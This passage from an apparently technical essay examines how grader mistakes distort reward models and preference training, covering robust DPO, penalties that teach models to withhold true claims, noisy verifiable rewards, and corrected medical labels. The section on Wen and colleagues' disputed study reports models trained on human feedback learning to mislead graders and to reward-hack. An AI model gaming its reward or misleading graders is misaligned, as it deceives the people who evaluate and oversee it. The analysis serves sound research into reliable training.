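| 75% | 1.10 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |

Random grading mistakes shrink the largest gaps between a reward model's scores the most. Suppose people prefer an answer without a serious factual error 99% of the time, and an answer in a livelier style 75% of the time. If scores add up, avoiding the error is worth about four times as much as the style before mistakes flip some of the labels, but only about twice as much afterward. Random mistakes can therefore make a reward model penalize serious errors too little, even though it still ranks each pair correctly.

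A developer who knows the flip rate can make up for the lost precision by collecting more labels. Estimating the 90% preference as precisely as with clean labels would take about six times as many comparisons.

### A loss that corrects for random flips

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, and an answer's score depends on how much likelier the model has become to write it. The lead of the chosen answer is

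$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]$$

where $\pi$ gives the model's current probabilities, $\pi_0$ gives its probabilities before training, and $\beta$ is a constant. The ordinary loss is $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$.

*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) replaces this with a loss that removes the effect of random flips on average. To derive it, let $m$ be the lead of the answer that really is better. The software sees $m$ when the label is right and $-m$ when it is flipped. The new loss $\tilde\ell$ has to average out to the ordinary loss on the correct label, whichever answer is better:

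$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\tilde\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\tilde\ell(-m) = \ell(m)$$
$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\tilde\ell(-m) + \varepsilon\,\tilde\ell(m) = \ell(-m)$$

Multiplying the first equation by $1-\varepsilon$ and the second by $\varepsilon$, then subtracting, gives

$$\tilde\ell(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With 20% of labels flipped, the corrected loss is 1.33 times the ordinary loss minus 0.33 times the loss for the opposite label. In tests on film-review sentiment and on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, the corrected method handled noisy preferences better than ordinary DPO and several other remedies.

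The divisor $1-2\varepsilon$ is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate when both kinds of mistake are equally common, so this correction has the same weakness as the one for published scores. When 40% of labels are flipped, the two multipliers are 3 and −2. At 49%, they are 25.5 and −24.5, and chance differences between labels outweigh everything else. At 50%, the formula divides by zero because the labels contain no information.

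Overestimating the flip rate can push the corrected preference above 100%. If the real rate is 20% but the developer assumes 30%, the correction turns the observed 74% into (0.74 − 0.3) / 0.4, or 110%. No finite lead fits that value, so the loss keeps falling as the model's lead for that answer grows.

#### The correction can make systematic errors worse

The derivation assumes that graders are equally likely to flip the label on any pair. Suppose instead that they flip 5% of labels on easy pairs, which make up 80% of the data, and 80% of labels on hard pairs. They still flip 20% of labels overall, and careful graders would still prefer the better answer 90% of the time in both groups.

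| Pairs | Flip rate | Labels favouring the better answer | After correcting for 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5% | 86% | 110% |
| Hard | 80% | 26% | 10% |

On the hard pairs, the labels already favour the worse answer, and the correction strengthens that preference. A developer who knew only the average flip rate could not tell that this was happening.

### How a model learns to withhold true claims

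Developers who want a model to say only what it knows can make a false claim cost more than a true one earns. Suppose a claim that graders judge true earns 1, a claim they judge false costs 3, and saying nothing earns 0. If graders reject a true claim with probability $q$, stating it earns on average

$$(1-q) - 3q = 1 - 4q$$

This is negative when $q$ is above 25%, so the model scores best by withholding any true claim that graders reject more than a quarter of the time. If half the graders checking Zamfir Arbore's job at *Românul* checked only his own Wikipedia page, mentioning the job would earn −1 on average. By the same arithmetic, stating a false claim earns a positive reward on average if graders accept it more than 75% of the time.

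If the penalty for a claim graded false is $c$, the model can state true claims that graders reject up to $1/(1+c)$ of the time. This limit is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 10% for a penalty of 9, so a harsher penalty makes the model withhold more true claims because of grader mistakes.

Graders' mistakes also change how sure the model has to be of a claim to benefit from stating it. With perfect graders and a penalty of 3, the model gains on average by stating a claim if it is more than 75% sure. If graders catch 80% of false claims but reject 20% of true ones, it has to be about 92% sure. If they reject more than 25% of true claims, the model loses on average by stating a claim even when it is certain.

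More labels from the same graders make the problem worse. Suppose graders reject a certain true claim 40% of the time, and the model learns to withhold a claim if at least 25% of its labels are rejections. With ten labels, there is a 17% chance that rejections stay below that threshold and the model learns to state the claim. With 100 labels, that chance is under 0.1%.

The published error rate may then fall, because withheld claims no longer count as mistakes. A measure that includes recall is more likely to show that claims are missing.

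A separate "could not determine" label helps if the reward treats it differently from "false". Suppose a claim gets 1 when a grader accepts it and −3 when a grader marks it false, and that 60% of graders accept a true claim while the other 40% find no evidence either way. If those 40% have to choose "false", the claim averages −0.6. If they can choose "could not determine" and that label gets 0, the claim averages 0.6. But an invented detail that 10% of graders accept and 90% can't check would then average 0.1. Giving "could not determine" −0.5 instead fixes this, since the true claim still averages 0.4 and the invented one averages −0.35.

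### A disputed study of misleading answers

Training can also reward answers whose mistakes are hard to spot. In 2024, Wen and colleagues gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge each of a model's answers. After the model was trained, people accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems, although the model had not improved at either task.

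The hurried graders only judged the answers for the study and did not supply the rewards used in training, so this isn't proof that the model learned to exploit them. For reading questions, the researchers used either a reward model built for the task or one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the original study's code. They concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task properly. When they corrected the problems in one experiment and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claim. The original figures are therefore poor evidence of how large the effect is, though the three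 don't dispute the general argument that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people.

### How many wrong labels can training tolerate?

Most recent tests of noisy rewards use tasks that software can check. In a typical setup, the model answers a question several times, and each answer $i$ earns a reward $R_i$ of 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

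$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{average reward}}{\text{standard deviation of the rewards}}$$

If eight of 16 answers match, each matching answer has an advantage of 1. If only one matches, its advantage is 3.9. If none match, all the rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from the question.

A wrong reference answer does more harm if the model often gives that answer, because training then reinforces a mistake the model already makes. If the model never gives it, the question is wasted, but the model learns nothing false from it.

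#### Two studies that seem to disagree

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, replaced some reference answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. They trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, usually with 2,048 questions. Most models did about as well with up to 30% of the answers replaced as with none replaced. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science even with 70% replaced. Llama models on those subjects, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, did worse once 50% were replaced.

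Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that earlier tests understated the harm from noise. In one test, a model trained only on supposedly wrong answers to mathematics problems came within 5% of one trained on clean data. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of those answers and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and the software sometimes failed to recognise the same answer in another format.

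Researchers used GPT-5 Pro to list the valid answers to each problem, then looked for supposedly wrong answers that matched one of them, using software and a second AI check. They removed these matches, which made up 16.4% of the data, then checked 100 of the remaining answers by hand and found no mistakes in the AI check. A model trained entirely on the remaining wrong answers was 8% to 10% less accurate than one trained on clean data, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its final answer in a box.

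At lower noise, the two studies' results are closer than their titles suggest. Zhu and Kang found a loss of only 1.5% with 10% wrong answers, which Rahman and colleagues might well call "close" to clean. At higher noise, much of the difference comes from what each study compares the trained model with. A Qwen model can improve a lot on its starting point, as Rahman and colleagues found, and still fall short of a model trained on clean labels, as Zhu and Kang found.

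Rahman and colleagues also used different data, keeping only questions that the model had answered correctly at least once in 16 attempts, so it always had some chance of finding the right answer. If 16.4% of their supposedly wrong answers were also correct, their noise rate would be about 59% rather than 70%.

#### Does the type of noise explain the rest?

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, attributes most of the apparent contradictions to differences in the type of noise, the training conditions and the budget. It contrasts labels flipped at random with wrong labels that follow the model's own errors. That distinction helps explain the results of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which simulated mistakes in the software tests that reward a programming model. Qwen3 8B stayed within 1 point of its noise-free score of 89.0% with 5% to 20% noise, and was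 2 points below it at 30%.

The type of noise can't explain the whole dispute, since Rahman and colleagues also used the model's own errors and still found considerable tolerance of wrong labels. The model's earlier training seems to matter too. Llama earned almost the same reward during mathematics training however many of the labels were wrong, which suggests that it memorised them. After further training on mathematics text and on worked solutions with explicit reasoning, a Llama model improved even with 70% of the labels wrong. Further training on worked solutions alone was not enough at that noise level.

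| Study and task | Source of the mistakes | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mathematics, science and graph puzzles | The model's most common wrong answer | Little change in most settings up to 30% noise |
| Zhu and Kang, mathematics | A model's wrong answers, checked again | 1.5% lower at 10% noise, about 10% lower at 100% |
| *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, programming | Simulated mistakes by the tests | Within 1 point up to 20% noise, 2 points lower at 30% |
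| Zhu and Kang, database queries | Real mistakes by people | 5.7% to 12.1% lower with 62% of examples wrong |

The study in the last row is the closest to human grading. People had written database queries to answer ordinary questions, and Zhu and Kang corrected 372 (62%) of a random 600 examples. They then trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original and corrected examples, and all five did better when trained on the corrected ones. Human mistakes can therefore harm large models too, but a 62% error rate is far higher than that of most factuality datasets.

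Correction methods did little in these tests. Zhu and Kang gave one method the exact noise rates for the mathematics data, which no ordinary project would know. With half the labels wrong, the method still did not consistently outperform uncorrected training. Like robust DPO, it assumes that mistakes are independent of the question.

### Why mathematics is a poor guide to facts

A model learning mathematics can pick up a method from the correctly labelled problems and use it on the mislabelled ones. Correct labels help much less with facts, because a model can't use labels on other people's biographies to work out whether Arbore worked for *Românul*. But if graders repeatedly mark true claims about minor jobs held by obscure people as false, the model could learn to leave such jobs out.

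Every mistake a person makes in labeling a claim in the model's own answer also changes the reward, whereas a wrong reference answer used by grading software has no effect unless at least one of the model's attempts matches it. Most mathematics tests give a model nothing to gain by not answering, so they can't show whether it would withhold correct answers.

Some mistakes human fact-checkers make probably resemble the more harmful kind in these experiments. For example, the model and the grader may both have relied on uncorrected copies of an official text. In that case, training reinforces a mistake the model already makes.

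Scattered mistakes about isolated facts may do little harm to average accuracy, since each one affects only a small part of what the model knows. But an average could hide a large loss on one kind of claim. Zhu and Kang leave open-ended answers to future work. Until someone tests them, a 30% tolerance for grader errors in mathematics is no reason to accept 30% false alarms on factual claims, particularly if the reward makes a model withhold claims that graders reject more than 25% of the time.

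Graders' error rates can also change during training, because the model's answers change. *Checking the Checkers* recommends measuring false positives and false negatives on the model's own outputs at both the start and the end. (In fact-checking, those are misses and false alarms respectively.)

### Training on better medical labels

MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can read a patient's notes and calculate a medical score, such as one that estimates stroke risk. OpenAI's GPT-4 extracted the facts from the notes, and software calculated the reference answers. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), Ye, Tawfik and colleagues estimate that at least 27% of the test labels are wrong or give a value that can't be calculated from the notes.

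Some of the mistakes were systematic. The software for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how conscious a patient is, counted one item twice. A model trained on those labels would learn the same error from every affected case. Other mistakes were isolated, such as an apparent mix-up between two blood proteins, haemoglobin and albumin.

To make better labels, the researchers had five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate each score without seeing the original answer. They generally kept a new label if at least four copies agreed, and accepted "not available" where the notes lacked the necessary facts. Physicians then worked out the answers to 50 test cases, chosen from those where the old and new labels differed most. The new labels matched the physicians' answers in 37 cases and the old ones in 10.

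The researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-8B on the same 4,593 cases, one with the original labels and one with the new ones.

| Test | Trained on original labels | Trained on new labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cases answered by physicians | 38.4% | 51.9% |
| 887 cases graded with the new labels | 62.6% | 71.4% |

Both copies started at 28% on the physicians' cases, so training on the original labels still helped, but less than half as much as training on the new ones.

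The 13.5-point gap, about seven of the 50 cases, is probably much larger than it would be on a random set, because the researchers picked cases where the two sets of labels disagreed. The published 95% interval, 10.6 to 16.6 points, is too narrow to account for the uncertainty from choosing so few cases. The larger test is also flawed, because a model gets credit for learning any mistakes in the new labels. On three related sets of medical questions, the advantage was only about 1 point.

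The study supports correcting training labels, but it provides little evidence about human graders in particular. AI produced much of both the old and the new training labels, and the physicians checked only test cases.

### What a "39% noise" estimate counts

Some published noise figures for preference datasets look alarming. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, give these estimates for five widely used ones:

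| Dataset | Who chose the labels | Examples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SHP | People | 47.8% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |

The figures come from Cleanlab, a program that compares each label with a model's prediction and flags labels that the prediction makes unlikely. A flagged label may still be correct. Pan and colleagues report no human check of the flags, so the 39% for HH-RLHF is the share of examples flagged, not a measured error rate.

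Preferences are also hard to predict. If half the labels in a dataset are "better" and half are "worse", random guesses will differ from about 50% of them even if every label is right. SHP's 48% is close enough to 50% that the model may simply have been unable to predict what people liked.

Some of the flags may come from how the researchers prepared HH-RLHF. They count 321,600 examples, exactly twice the 160,800 comparisons in the dataset's training portion, which suggests that they split each pair into a "good" answer and a "bad" one. If so, an excellent answer that lost to a slightly better one would be labeled "bad". A model given only that answer could reasonably predict "good", and the program would then flag a sound comparison.

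People who compared answers for HH-RLHF judged which was more helpful or less harmful, so their choices don't measure factual accuracy. A person can prefer one answer for its tone while knowing that both are true.

### Learning from a few clean labels

If graders make mistakes more often on some claims than others, a correction needs a separate flip rate for each kind of claim, or even for each claim. Those rates can't be estimated from ordinary labels alone, because a claim that graders often reject may be false, or true but hard to check. A small set of careful labels can help distinguish the two cases.

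Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use such a set to train a reward model on single answers labelled good or bad. A small network reads each answer and estimates two rates, $\mu$ for the chance that graders call a good answer bad, and $\nu$ for the chance that they call a bad answer good. The method then applies the Rogan-Gladen correction to each label $r$, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad:

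$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - \nu}{1 - \mu - \nu}$$

Suppose $\mu$ is 40% and $\nu$ is 10%. A "good" label becomes 1.8 and a "bad" label becomes −0.2. If the answer really is good, 60% of graders will say so, and the average label is 0.6 × 1.8 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 1. If it is bad, the average is 0.

The two rates are unknown at first, so the network adjusts its estimates of them until the corrected values match the clean labels on similar answers as closely as possible. The reward model then trains on the noisy labels with a corrected loss, which has the same form as robust DPO's when $\mu$ and $\nu$ are equal.

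The researchers kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the rest. The table shows how well the resulting reward models predicted the clean test labels, measured by $R^2$. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and negative values are worse.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
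| One flip rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Best competing method | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Much of the improvement comes from estimating a separate rate for each answer, which fits the earlier examples where a single average rate failed. The better reward models also helped in later training. A Qwen3-8B model trained with CleanRM's scores got 79% on HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, compared with 67% with an uncorrected reward model and 75% with the best competing method.

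These results are promising, but the mistakes were simulated. The researchers based each label's chance of being flipped on a model's scores for the answers, so the flip rates depended on features a network can find in the text. Graders' factual mistakes often depend on something outside the text. The wording of the Arbore claim, for example, doesn't show that the evidence is on the newspaper's page. A network might learn that graders often reject claims about minor historical jobs, but it couldn't identify which of those rejections were mistakes.

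To get clean labels, the researchers also assumed that the datasets' existing ratings of helpfulness, overall quality and severity of harm were correct, then added noise to the rest of the labels. A fact-checking project would have to create its own clean labels, and if its specialists shared the ordinary graders' blind spots, the method would preserve the resulting mistakes.

The amount of work may be reasonable. Carefully labeling 5% of 10,000 claims means 500 labels, or about 170 hours at 20 minutes each. On UltraFeedback, about 60% of the clean set gave most of the benefit, and labeling only that share would take roughly 100 hours.

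A project with fewer clean labels can still use them to look for true claims that its reward would teach a model to withhold. If specialists confirm that 50 medical claims are true, and ordinary graders rejected 5 of them, the false-alarm rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 21%. With a penalty of 3, the reward would not teach the model to withhold the average true medical claim, though it might do so for some individual claims. If graders rejected 20 of the 50, the project should stop using their "false" labels on medical claims as penalties until specialists have checked those labels.
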